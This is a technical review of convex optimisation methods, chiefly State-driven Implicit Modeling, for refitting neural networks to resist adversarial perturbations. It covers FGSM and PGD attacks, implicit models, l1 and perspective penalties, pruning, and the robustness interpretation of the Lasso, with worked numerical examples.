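# Convex relaxations for training adversarially robust neural networks: how perspective and l1 penalties trade off robustness and accuracy

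## Adversarial perturbations, convex problems and implicit models

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and call a network robust if it keeps its answer. Training on altered images is one of the most effective defences, but it is often unstable. A smaller line of work instead uses convex optimisation, which deals with problems where any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. The question is whether choosing weights by solving a convex problem can make a network harder to fool, and how much accuracy it would lose on ordinary images.

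In *State-driven Implicit Modeling for Sparsity and Robustness in Neural Networks*, Tsai, Decugis and colleagues (2022) refitted a small trained network using a method they named State-driven Implicit Modeling (SIM). They found that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (the l1 penalty) left the network harder to fool than a penalty designed to remove weights (the perspective relaxation), but the perspective relaxation was better at shrinking the network without loss of accuracy. Their evidence on robustness is limited to one four-layer network, one data set of clothing pictures, one simple attack and twelve refitted models.

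### Attacks and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker treats an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, picks a wrong label, and looks for the smallest change that makes the network output that label while keeping every pixel in range. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale brought accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) works with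 essentially the same definition.

An attacker without limits could swap the picture for another one, so any claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest absolute change in any one pixel, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, if all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 grey picture shift by 1/255, one grey level in an 8-bit image, the change has an l-infinity norm of 1/255 (about 0.004), an l2 norm of 28/255 (about 0.11) and an l1 norm of 784/255 (about 3.1). From here on, ε is a per-pixel limit (an l-infinity budget) unless another norm appears beside it.

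Tsai and colleagues justify using l-infinity attacks by saying that this set of perturbations includes those bounded in every other norm. That is true only when ε is the same number in each norm. For example, an l2 bound of 0.11 lets the attacker change a single pixel by 28 grey levels, which an l-infinity bound of 1/255 does not allow.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. A weaker attack causes fewer errors, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the network's answer, and it provides a lower bound.

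The attack in the SIM experiments is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It starts from the loss L, the quantity that training tries to reduce and that grows as the network's output departs from the true label y. The gradient of L with respect to the image x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the full budget:

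x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

A weighted sum shows why a step as crude as FGSM works. Suppose, for illustration, that a score adds up 784 pixels with weights of size 0.1 and mixed signs. At ε = 1/255, FGSM moves the score by 784 × 0.1 / 255, about 0.31, because every pixel change moves the score in the same direction. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical movement would be 28 times smaller, about 0.011. The movement FGSM produces grows with the number of pixels, so tiny changes to many pixels can shift the score a lot.

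For logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. A deep network is not linear, so FGSM only approximates that change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal. Undefended networks of the time still performed badly against it. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise one network's error rate to 89.4%, and training on FGSM examples lowered the rate to 17.9%. That budget is about 64 grey levels, which people accept on MNIST because its digits are almost pure black and white. The SIM experiments used budgets of one and two grey levels.

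Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α. Each iteration moves the image by α along the sign of the gradient, clips every pixel to within ε of its original value, and recomputes the gradient at the new image. Recomputing the gradient gives PGD its advantage over FGSM, because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. A network may do well against FGSM and badly against PGD, so results from FGSM alone may overstate its robustness.

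Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that, for typical networks, no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they said that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

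### Convexity, penalties and relaxations

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Solving a convex problem means finding the lowest value of a convex function over a convex set. Such problems are useful in practice because every local minimum is a global one.

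An example with one weight illustrates the other two terms (the numbers are again made up). Suppose a weight w should be near 1, and the error is (w − 1)². This function is convex, and its minimum is at w = 1. Now suppose that we also want a small network, so we add a penalty, which is a term in the objective that discourages something. Here the penalty is 0.5 whenever w is not zero. The total is 1 at w = 0, jumps to about 1.5 right beside it, and then falls to 0.5 at w = 1. A solver that starts at zero and uses only nearby values will stay there, although w = 1 is better. Comparing the two cases is easy for one weight, but fifty thousand weights, each zero or nonzero, have too many combinations to check.

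A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one, here by replacing the count of non-zero weights with a convex term that never exceeds it. For weights between −1 and 1, the absolute value |w| is such a term, so the relaxed problem is to minimise (w − 1)² + 0.5|w|. Its minimum is 0.4375, at w = 0.75. Because |w| never exceeds the count, this is a valid lower bound on the original problem's minimum of 0.5. But the relaxation also shrinks the weight from 1 to 0.75, which the original penalty would not do. Raising the coefficient of |w| to 2 makes w exactly zero. The l1 penalty and the perspective relaxation are both convex replacements for the number of non-zero weights, but they shrink the surviving weights differently.

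Ordinary network training is not convex because the activation function is non-linear and the weights of one layer multiply those of the next (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020, *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*). The activation here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with one hidden unit, hidden weight v and output weight α, which should turn the input 1 into the output 1. Both v = 4, α = 1/4 and v = 1/4, α = 4 do this perfectly. If the loss were convex, the average of these two solutions would be perfect too, but averaging them sets both weights to 2.125, and the network outputs about 4.5 instead of 1.

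### Which part of the problem becomes convex

Mądry and colleagues write robust training as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer search looks for the weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average over the data:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

For a deep network, neither search is a convex problem. Papers on convex methods for robustness make different parts of it convex, so their guarantees differ.

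SIM makes the choice of weights convex by holding the hidden values fixed. In the one-unit network above, fixing v at 4 makes the hidden value 4 and the loss (4α − 1)², which is a parabola in α. On a larger scale, SIM records the hidden values of an already trained network on a sample of inputs and solves for new weights that reproduce them. The problem has no inner search for an adversarial perturbation, so any robustness must come from the penalty on the weights.

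For networks with a single hidden layer, the whole training problem can be made convex with nothing frozen. On a given training set, a hidden ReLU has only a finite number of on/off patterns across the examples. Pilanci and Ergen give each pattern its own linear weights, constrained to match the pattern, and show that the resulting convex problem has the same optimal value as ordinary training of a wide enough network with a squared penalty on its weights. Because there can be so many patterns, the worst-case computing time grows as d³r³(n/r)^(3r) for n examples of dimension d and rank r (the number of independent directions in the data). With 1,000 examples of rank 10, the last factor alone is 10 to the power of 60. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, sample a manageable number of patterns instead, and also include adversarial perturbations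 in the convex problem.

A third body of work makes the attacker's search convex. As the input ranges over all permitted changes, the network's outputs form a non-convex region. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) encloses this region in a larger convex one and bounds the worst point there. If even that point gets the right label, no permitted attack can succeed. If it gets a wrong label, the test is inconclusive, because the point may lie outside the original region. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes exact verifiers, which take exponential time, from relaxed ones, which are efficient but incomplete. Training against such a bound is still a non-convex problem in the weights, as Bai and colleagues point out, so the guarantee applies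 to the trained network but not to the optimization that produced it.

### Implicit models

SIM does not work with layers. It uses implicit models, in the form that El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues set out in *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019). All hidden values go into one vector x, the state, and an equation with x on both sides defines it:

x = φ(Ax + Bu)

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the input, y is the vector of output scores, and φ is an activation function such as the ReLU, applied to each entry. The matrix A connects the state to itself, B connects the input to the state, C connects the state to the output, and D connects the input directly to the output. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) uses the reciprocal as an example of a quantity defined by an equation: 1/s is the number z that solves sz − 1 = 0, and one can reach it by repeatedly correcting a guess, without dividing.

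A layered network is a special case of an implicit model. If its hidden layers are stacked into one vector, A has non-zero entries only where one layer feeds the next. The network that Tsai and colleagues started from has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, so the state has 112 entries and A has 112 × 112 = 12,544. The layered network can use only 64 × 32 + 32 × 16 = 2,560 of them (calculated from the layer sizes). An implicit model can also use the other entries, which represent connections that skip a layer, run within one or lead backwards.

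Loops bring a difficulty that layered networks do not have, since the equation for x may have several solutions or none. With a single state and a ReLU it reads x = max(0, ax + b). For a = 2 and b = −1, both x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it. For a = 2 and b = 1, nothing does. An implicit model is well-posed if the equation has exactly one solution for every b. A simple way to look for the solution is to insert a guess on the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat:

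| Model | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

With a = 0.5, both sequences approach 2, the only solution, and each step halves the remaining distance. With a = 2, each step doubles the gap between successive values, so the sequence diverges.

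The same argument works for any number of states. We write κ for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. If two guesses x and x′ differ by at most d in every entry, then entry i of Ax + Bu differs between them by at most the sum of |Aij| · d over j, which is at most κd. The ReLU and the other common activation functions never widen the gap between two numbers, so after one step the guesses differ by at most κd in every entry. If κ is below 1, repeating the step shrinks the difference towards zero. The equation therefore has at most one solution, since a step would bring two distinct solutions closer together, but it must leave every solution unchanged. The change from one guess to the next also shrinks at least as fast as the powers of κ, so the guesses converge to a limit, which solves the equation.

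SIM imposes this condition with κ = 0.99, so the guaranteed convergence is slow. Cutting an initial error by a factor of 100 can take up to 459 steps (arithmetic). A layered network needs only as many steps as it has hidden layers.

The row-sum condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a = −3 and b = 1, the one-state equation has the single solution x = 0.25, although the iteration from zero alternates between 0 and 1 forever. El Ghaoui and colleagues also give a weaker condition, that the largest eigenvalue of |A|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1. Every layered network meets it, since the eigenvalues of its A are all zero. But the weaker condition does not define a convex set. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with a 4 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere has only zero eigenvalues, as does one with the 4 in its lower left corner, but their average has an eigenvalue of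 2. The row-sum condition does define a convex set, since the largest row sum of an average of two matrices is never above the larger of their largest row sums. It also loses little generality. For the ReLU and similar functions, El Ghaoui and colleagues show that rescaling the state turns any model that meets the eigenvalue condition into one with row sums below 1 and the same predictions.

Recent papers still use implicit models and this argument. *Solve the Loop* (2026), on models for language and reasoning, uses the same kind of contraction to get a unique solution, but assumes the contraction only in a neighbourhood of that solution. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) keep the row-sum bound while they train controllers for physical systems, and describe that training as a non-convex heuristic. A convex constraint on A is therefore not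 enough to make training convex. SIM's training is convex because it also fixes the hidden values.

A unique state is not necessarily stable either. For example, a single state with a = 0.99 and an input weight of 1 satisfies SIM's bound. For a positive input u, the solution is x = 100u, so changing the input by 0.01 moves the state by 1.

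## Matching the states and outputs of a trained network

SIM starts from a baseline network that has already had its ordinary training. For the robustness experiments, Tsai and colleagues used the small network, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, and 10 outputs. Given m sample images, SIM looks for an implicit model that reproduces the baseline's hidden values using weights with a lower value of a chosen penalty.

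The original motive was to reduce computing time. Training an implicit model usually requires computing gradients through the equation that defines the state, and El Ghaoui and colleagues show that this means solving a second equation of the same kind at every training step. SIM avoids those gradients because it takes the states from the baseline and keeps them fixed.

### Recording the hidden values

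A hidden unit has two values for each image: the weighted sum that reaches it (the pre-activation value) and the ReLU of that sum (the post-activation value). SIM stacks the pre-activation values of all layers in one column, z, and the post-activation values in another, x, with the last hidden layer on top, so x = φ(z). Placing the columns for all m images side by side gives the matrices Z and X. The images form a matrix U, and the baseline's output scores form a matrix Ŷ.

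Tsai and colleagues illustrate the stacking with a network of three weight matrices:

x₁ = φ(W₀u), x₂ = φ(W₁x₁), ŷ = W₂x₂

Here z is W₁x₁ stacked on W₀u, and x is x₂ stacked on x₁. The weights of the equivalent implicit model form a block matrix, in which each row shows what feeds one part of the model:

| | from x₂ | from x₁ | from the input u |
|---|---|---|---|
| into x₂ | 0 | W₁ | 0 |
| into x₁ | 0 | 0 | W₀ |
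| into the output | W₂ | 0 | 0 |

The four cells at the top left are A, the two to their right are B, the two below A are C, and the bottom right cell is D. The layered network uses three of the nine cells, while SIM may put weights in any of the nine, for example to skip a layer (the top right cell) or to create a loop (from x₂ into x₁).

SIM needs only the recorded values, so there is no need to work out the block matrix of a complicated baseline. However, convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and SIM does not force these repeated weights to stay equal. In an example from El Ghaoui and colleagues, a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 image has four weights, which fill 16 entries of the corresponding matrix. Tsai and colleagues also refitted a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-100 set of colour pictures, but do not explain how they handled the repeated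 weights when counting parameters. The clothing network has no convolutions, so the problem does not affect the robustness results.

### Rescaling the layers

An ordinary trained network may exceed the limit of 0.99 that SIM sets on the row sums of A. Rescaling the state fixes this without changing the predictions. The rescaling divides a unit's incoming weights by a positive number s and multiplies its outgoing weights by s. The two steps cancel because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number.

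In their proof for layered networks, Tsai and colleagues set s for each unit to 1 plus the sum of |Aij| · sj over the units that feed it, working upwards from the first hidden layer. The new row sum of unit i is then (si − 1)/si, which is below 1. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are single units and W₁ = 4. The factors are 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so the weight becomes 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. (The printed proof applies the factors the wrong way round, which would turn the 4 into 20. The theorem is still correct.)

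The training procedure uses a simpler rule, which divides every weight matrix by the same number c. This number is γ times the largest row sum in any layer, where γ is greater than 1. All row sums are then at most 1/γ, so the rescaled baseline meets the limit of 0.99 if γ is at least about 1.01.

The simpler rule does change the outputs. Each layer divides by c again, so the first hidden layer shrinks by c, the second by c², and the scores of a network with four weight matrices by c⁴. The top-scoring class stays the same because all ten scores shrink by the same factor. This holds for a network without bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each weighted sum. A bias in the second layer would have to shrink by c², not c. The shrinkage matters when SIM allows small errors in the match. With c = 2, the scores shrink by a factor of 16, so a squared error in them counts 1/256 as much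 as before, while a squared error in the first layer counts 1/4 as much. Tsai and colleagues report neither γ nor c, so readers cannot tell how closely the new models had to follow each layer. This point about scale is derived from their rule and does not appear in the paper.

### The convex problem

With Z, X, U and Ŷ fixed, the exact version of SIM is:

minimise f(A, B, C, D)

subject to Z = AX + BU, Ŷ = CX + DU, and ‖A‖∞ ≤ κ

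The function f is the penalty, such as the l1 penalty or the perspective relaxation, and ‖A‖∞ is the largest absolute row sum of A. The first equation is state matching and the second is output matching.

The experiments use a relaxed version, which moves both equations into the objective:

minimise f(A, B, C, D) + λ₁‖Z − (AX + BU)‖² + λ₂‖Ŷ − (CX + DU)‖²

subject to ‖A‖∞ ≤ κ

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Larger λ₁ and λ₂ force a closer match, and both default to 0.1. The squares are summed over the images, not averaged, so doubling the sample size doubles the weight of the matching terms relative to the penalty.

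In ordinary training of an implicit model, A and X are both unknown and are multiplied together. Fixing X makes AX linear in the weights. Fixing Z removes φ from the problem, because φ(Z) = X and so any weights that satisfy AX + BU = Z give the right state. El Ghaoui and colleagues had already noted that the training problem is convex in the weights once X is given, and suggested alternating between updating the weights and updating X. SIM updates the weights once, using an X taken from a trained network.

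The problem also splits into small pieces. Row i of Z depends only on row i of A and row i of B, and the limit on row sums applies to each row separately. If the penalty is a sum over individual weights, every row becomes a problem of its own. For exact matching, with z now standing for one unit's pre-activation values across all m images, the task is to find vectors a and b such that:

z = Xᵀa + Uᵀb, with the absolute values in a summing to at most κ

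The clothing network has 112 such problems for the hidden units and 10 for the outputs. The output problems have no limit on their row sums. Each problem has 112 + 784 = 896 unknowns. Tsai and colleagues solved them in parallel with a commercial solver on 60 processors, which all read X and U from shared memory.

Some useful penalties would prevent the problem from being split by row. El Ghaoui and colleagues describe a convex one that removes a pixel from the model entirely by penalising a whole column of B and D at once, which ties all the rows together.

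### How much freedom the samples leave

Each row has 896 unknowns and one equation per image, so 500 images whose recorded values are linearly independent leave 396 directions in which the row's weights can change without affecting the match. The penalty determines which of the matching solutions is chosen. Tsai and colleagues give the total number of equations as (n + p)m, for n states, p inputs and m images. With q outputs it should be (n + q)m, but the condition they derive from it, m < n + p, is correct.

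A small invented example shows how different the exact solutions can be. Take the three-matrix network above with two pixels and one unit per layer. The first unit computes 0.8 times the first pixel and ignores the second, and W₁ = 0.5. For the image (1, 0.5), the baseline has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4. The row for x₂ has four weights and has to satisfy a single equation:

0.4a₁ + 0.8a₂ + b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 0.4

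The table lists four exact solutions, and the value of x₂ that each gives when the second pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Solution | a₁ (from x₂) | a₂ (from x₁) | b₁ (pixel 1) | b₂ (pixel 2) | Sum of absolute weights | x₂ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Pixel 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Pixel 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
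| Loop and both pixels | 0.9 | 0 | −0.46 | 1 | 2.36 | 1.40 |

All four solutions match the baseline exactly on the sampled image and stay within the limit of 0.99. But in the last one, a change of 0.1 in a pixel that the baseline doesn't use changes the state by 1. The l1 penalty would select the second solution, which has the smallest sum of absolute weights.

The weights have less freedom as the number of images, m, grows. Once there are at least 896 images and the recorded values have full rank (no state or pixel is a fixed linear combination of the others), each row of weights has only one exact solution. That solution must be the baseline's own weights, since they already solve the equations. Exact matching on a large sample would therefore return the baseline unchanged, whatever the penalty.

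However, full rank is unlikely in practice. If a pixel is black in every sampled image, the equations do not restrict its weights, and either penalty sets them to zero. If a first-layer unit is active on every sampled image, its value is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, so SIM can substitute the unit for those pixels or the pixels for the unit. In one sparse model that Tsai and colleagues plotted, some columns of B are zero, so those pixels do not affect the hidden state.

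The number of images also limits how many weights a fit can use. For the l1 penalty with m images, a standard result in linear programming implies that some best solution has at most m + 1 non-zero weights in each row. With 100 images, 122 rows of about 100 weights make 12,200, against 52,896 in the baseline, a sparsity of about 77%. The same calculation gives 54% for 200 images. Tsai and colleagues report exactly these sparsities under the perspective relaxation, which in its standard form treats weights below 1 in the same way as the l1 penalty. At 300 images the limit implies a sparsity of at least 31%, and they report 36%. They used the same penalty settings for all six perspective models and changed only the number of images, so the sample size, not the strength of the penalty, seems to have determined how sparse these models were.

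Three of the six l1 models used 900, 1,000 and 2,000 images, all more than 896. If the recorded values had full rank, these models could differ from the baseline only because the matching was relaxed. Relaxed matching can also make a model larger, which can produce the negative sparsities in the paper. A fit with a nonzero weight in every position has 122 × 896 = 109,312 weights, about twice as many as the baseline, and a sparsity of −107%.

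### The cost of inexact matching

Relaxed matching leaves a residual, the part of the pre-activation values that the new weights do not reproduce. In a layered network, an error in one layer passes only through the later layers to the output, but an implicit model can feed it back into the state. The following bound on the resulting error is not in the SIM paper, though the argument resembles the one El Ghaoui and colleagues use for errors in A.

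Take one image u, with baseline state x̂ and pre-activation values z. The residual is r = z − (Ax̂ + Bu), so the baseline state satisfies

x̂ = φ(Ax̂ + Bu + r)

The new model settles at a state x of its own, with x = φ(Ax + Bu). The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so in every entry

|x − x̂| ≤ |A| |x − x̂| + |r|

Moving the first term to the left and inverting gives

|x − x̂| ≤ (I − |A|)⁻¹ |r|

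The inverse equals I + |A| + |A|² + …, which has no negative entries, so multiplying by it preserves the inequality. Each further term represents one more pass of the error through the model. If the row sums of A are at most κ, the total error is at most 1/(1 − κ) times the largest residual, or 100 times for κ = 0.99.

A single state with a = 0.99 can reach this factor, because a residual of 0.01 moves the state by 1, as does an input change of 0.01. The worst case is this large because SIM permits loops. If the new model keeps the layered form with three hidden layers, the sum stops after |A|² and the factor is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 3.

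The error in the output scores is then at most |C|(I − |A|)⁻¹|r| plus the output-matching residual. SIM penalises the two residuals separately and evaluates the output equation at the baseline's state, not at the state the new model reaches. Both residuals can therefore be small even if the new model's scores differ from the baseline's when it runs by itself.

The penalty affects how large the residuals can get. The rescaled baseline satisfies the constraints with no residual, so the best solution's objective can be no higher than the baseline's. The weighted sum of squared residuals is therefore at most the amount by which the new weights lower the penalty. One l1 model used 600 images, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.001 on the l1 penalty. If the absolute sum of its weights were 500 lower than the baseline's (an invented figure), the squared residuals could add up to at most 5. Over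 122 × 600 values, the typical residual would then be at most about 0.008, which the loops could amplify to 0.8 in the worst case. Two other l1 models used 0.01 for all three coefficients, which raises the limit on the sum of squared residuals a hundredfold for the same reduction in the absolute sum of the weights.

These limits apply to the sampled images only. On any other image, the residual can be larger.

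### Convex pruning one layer at a time

The idea of keeping a trained network's hidden values and replacing its weights is older than SIM. Aghasi, Abdi and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Net-Trim* for pruning, the removal of weights from a network. For each layer separately, Net-Trim takes the recorded inputs and outputs and looks for the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the outputs to within a tolerance. One demonstration used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to separate 200 points on two spirals. Net-Trim removed more than 93% of the weights between the hidden layers with a negligible change in the network's response.

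Net-Trim requires a ReLU unit's new weighted sum to stay close to the old value if the unit was active, but only to be zero or negative if it was off. Both conditions are convex. SIM also requires inactive units to match their exact negative values, so Net-Trim has more freedom to remove weights. This freedom might reduce robustness. A unit at −0.8 in the baseline needs a considerable change in the input to switch on, but Net-Trim may move it to zero, where a tiny change could be enough. This is an inference from the constraints that neither group tested.

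Errors also build up more slowly in Net-Trim, which keeps the layers and so has no loops. Aghasi and colleagues prove that if each layer is rescaled so that its absolute weights sum to 1, the error at any layer is at most the sum of the tolerances up to that point. This version prunes each layer independently. A second version feeds each layer the output of the layers already pruned, which can remove more weights but requires processing the layers in order. It also needs looser tolerances, because the original weights may no longer reproduce the original outputs from the altered inputs.

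Net-Trim has a guarantee that Tsai and colleagues do not give for SIM. In *Fast Convex Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Aghasi, Abdi and Romberg (2018) assume that some set of weights with at most s non-zero entries per unit reproduces a layer exactly, and that the layer's inputs are random and sufficiently varied. Solving the l1 problem then finds those weights from a number of samples proportional to s log(N/s), where N is the number of inputs. For N = 784 and s = 50, this expression is about 138, which the theorem multiplies by an unspecified constant. Aghasi, Abdi and Romberg report removing 90% to 98% of connections with very little loss of test accuracy, and they published their code. Tsai and colleagues describe their implementation in some detail but do not link to it.

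Among later papers on pruning, *A Convex-optimization-based Layer-wise Post-training Pruner for Large Language Models* (2024) applies convex layer-wise pruning to language models, where memory is the main concern. It gives the example of OPT-175B, which needs at least five 80-gigabyte graphics processors just to load its weights.

SIM's direct successor, *Constrained Implicit Learning Framework for Neural Network Sparsification* (Tsai, Gao and El Ghaoui, 2025), also focuses on model size. It turns a trained network into an implicit model by solving a least-squares problem with constraints or penalties that favour zeros, and adds an algorithm that runs in parallel. Tsai et al. tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on 20NewsGroup, a collection of texts, and describe it as especially effective at high pruning rates. Like SIM, it needed only a moderate part of the training data. They call this a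 sign of robustness in their abstract, but make no claim there about adversarial attacks.

### Labels and attacks

SIM never uses the true labels. Ŷ contains the baseline's scores, so if the baseline misclassifies a shirt as a coat, the new model has to do the same. The baseline classified about 80% of the test images correctly, and a model that matched it perfectly on every image would misclassify the same remaining 20% or so. Training on the true labels can also be convex. In the more general training problem of El Ghaoui and colleagues, a convex loss compares CX + DU with the true labels, and the problem is convex when X is fixed.

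SIM does not use attacked images either. Adding them would keep the problem convex if the attacks were computed beforehand, but Tsai and colleagues did not try this. For a fixed set of changes Δ to the images, the extra condition Z = AX + B(U + Δ) is linear in A and B, and requires the new model to reach the same state for the attacked image as for the original. This condition would cover only attacks designed against the baseline, and an attacker could design new ones against the refitted model.

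The equations match the baseline's values at a set of points. An attack like FGSM depends on how quickly the scores change around those points, which the equations constrain only weakly when there are fewer images than unknowns.

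## The l1 penalty and the effect of small input changes

How far an attacker can move a score depends on the weights, and for a plain weighted sum the l1 norm of the weights gives the answer exactly. Take a score w·u, which multiplies each pixel of the image u by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes pixel j by δj, the score changes by the sum of wjδj over all pixels. When no pixel may move by more than ε, each term is at most ε|wj|, and setting δj = ε · sign(wj) reaches this maximum at every pixel at once. So:

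largest change in w·u = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

For the 784 weights of size 0.1 in the earlier illustration, the l1 norm is 78.4, which gives the same 0.31 as before at one grey level. (The formula ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, which can only make the change smaller.)

The norm of w that determines how far an attacker can move the score depends on how the budget is measured. An l2 budget of r can move the score by r times the l2 norm of w, and an l1 budget of r can move it by r times the largest absolute weight. In each case, the norm applied to the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the budget. The choice of budget matters because the same weights can be small in one norm and large in another. For example, a score with 784 weights of 0.1 and a score with a single weight of 2.8 both have an l2 norm of 2.8. A per-pixel budget of one grey level moves the first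 score by 0.31 and the second by only 0.011. An l2 budget of 0.11 moves both by 0.31, since the attacker can put the whole change into the one pixel that affects the second score.

### Adversarial training of a linear model

Linear regression predicts a number y by w·u, with error e = y − w·u. An attacker can push the prediction up or down by ε‖w‖₁, and will choose the direction that makes the error larger. The worst absolute error is therefore |e| + ε‖w‖₁, and training against this attacker means solving:

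minimise over w the average of (|e| + ε‖w‖₁)²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this formula for any norm, with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₁. The formula removes the inner search for an attack, and the remaining problem is convex.

The usual way to combine regression with an l1 penalty is the Lasso, which minimises the average of e² plus λ‖w‖₁. Multiplying out the adversarial objective shows how it differs:

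average of e² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average of |e|) + ε²‖w‖₁²

The middle term looks like an l1 penalty, but its coefficient shrinks as the fit improves. For a single sample with input 1 and target 1, the Lasso with λ = 0.5 gives w = 0.75, as in the example in the first section. With ε = 0.5, the adversarial objective is the square of |1 − w| + 0.5|w|. Raising w from 0 to 1 reduces |1 − w| faster than it increases 0.5|w|, so the best weight is exactly 1. The best weight is 1 for every ε below 1 and 0 for every ε above 1, whereas the Lasso weight shrinks gradually as λ grows.

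Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this abrupt change is general. When a model has more weights than samples and the samples are linearly independent, there is a threshold for ε at or below which adversarial training returns the weights with the smallest l1 norm among those that fit the data perfectly. The Lasso approaches such a solution only as λ goes to zero. Once ε is large enough, adversarial training sets all weights to zero.

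Between these extremes the two methods can be very similar. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues varied λ and ε and found the two sequences of solutions almost indistinguishable. They prove an exact match when the targets are positive, every input averages zero over the data and the weights are small enough. Pixel values between 0 and 1 must be centred to meet the second condition. One practical difference is that a good λ depends on how noisy the targets are, while a good ε does not, because the average of |e| in the middle term already grows with the noise.

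For classification, the l1 norm ends up inside the loss. Let the label y be 1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·u) is positive when the sign of the score is right. The attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁. With the logistic loss, as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) writes it, each example then contributes:

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·u) + ε‖w‖₁))

Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 0.31. The attack then raises the loss by about 0.002 for an image with a margin of 5 and by 0.17 for an image with a margin of 0. A separate penalty of ε‖w‖₁ would add 0.31 in both cases, even though the attack is very unlikely to succeed on the first image.

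Neither paper mentions that the threshold result links SIM to adversarial training. With exact matching, the l1 version of SIM finds the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce each output score on the sampled images. Adversarial regression solves the same problem when the budget is small. So if there are fewer than 896 images and their recorded values are linearly independent, each output row that SIM returns also solves adversarial regression for budgets up to some threshold.

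But the attacker in this equivalence changes the 112 hidden values and the 784 pixels separately, each within the same budget. A real attacker changes only the pixels, which may cause the network's hidden values to change by much more than that budget. The equivalence holds only up to a budget that depends on the data, and nobody has calculated that limit for the clothing network.

### The attacker behind the Lasso

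A different equivalence applies to relaxed matching, where the fit has errors. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed that the Lasso itself solves a worst-case problem. Their attacker disturbs one feature at a time across the whole data set. In the case of images, a feature is one pixel, and its values over all the samples form a list. The attacker may add any list of changes whose l2 norm is at most c, and may do so for every pixel. If r is the list of errors over all samples, the worst case is:

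largest ‖r‖₂ after the attack = ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁

The right-hand side is an upper limit because the disturbance of pixel j changes r by a vector of length at most c|wj|, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. The attacker reaches this limit by making all these changes point in the same direction as r. Minimising the right-hand side gives the same weights as the Lasso for a suitable λ, although the error here is not squared.

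Xu and colleagues use this result to explain why the Lasso sets weights to zero. Essentially, a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance. Sparsity and this type of robustness therefore have the same cause. However, they prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable. A stable algorithm learns nearly the same predictor when one training example changes.

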